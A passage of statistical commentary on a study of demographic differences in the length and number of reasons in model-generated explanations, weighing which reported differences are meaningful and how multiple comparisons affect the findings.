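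These figures are weak evidence of bias because they don't show which explanation was longer. Like a divergence estimated from a small sample, their average would be above zero even if the lengths varied only by chance. Veldanda did not measure how much explanations varied between two people from the same group, or between two runs of the same case.

The signed differences, which show direction, are more informative. Explanations for racial minorities were on average 2.2 words shorter than those for White people, which was not statistically significant. Explanations for women were a significant 17.3 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, but this is based on only eight cases given to five models. Four of the study's 25 signed differences were significant without a correction for multiple comparisons,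 and chance alone would produce about one.
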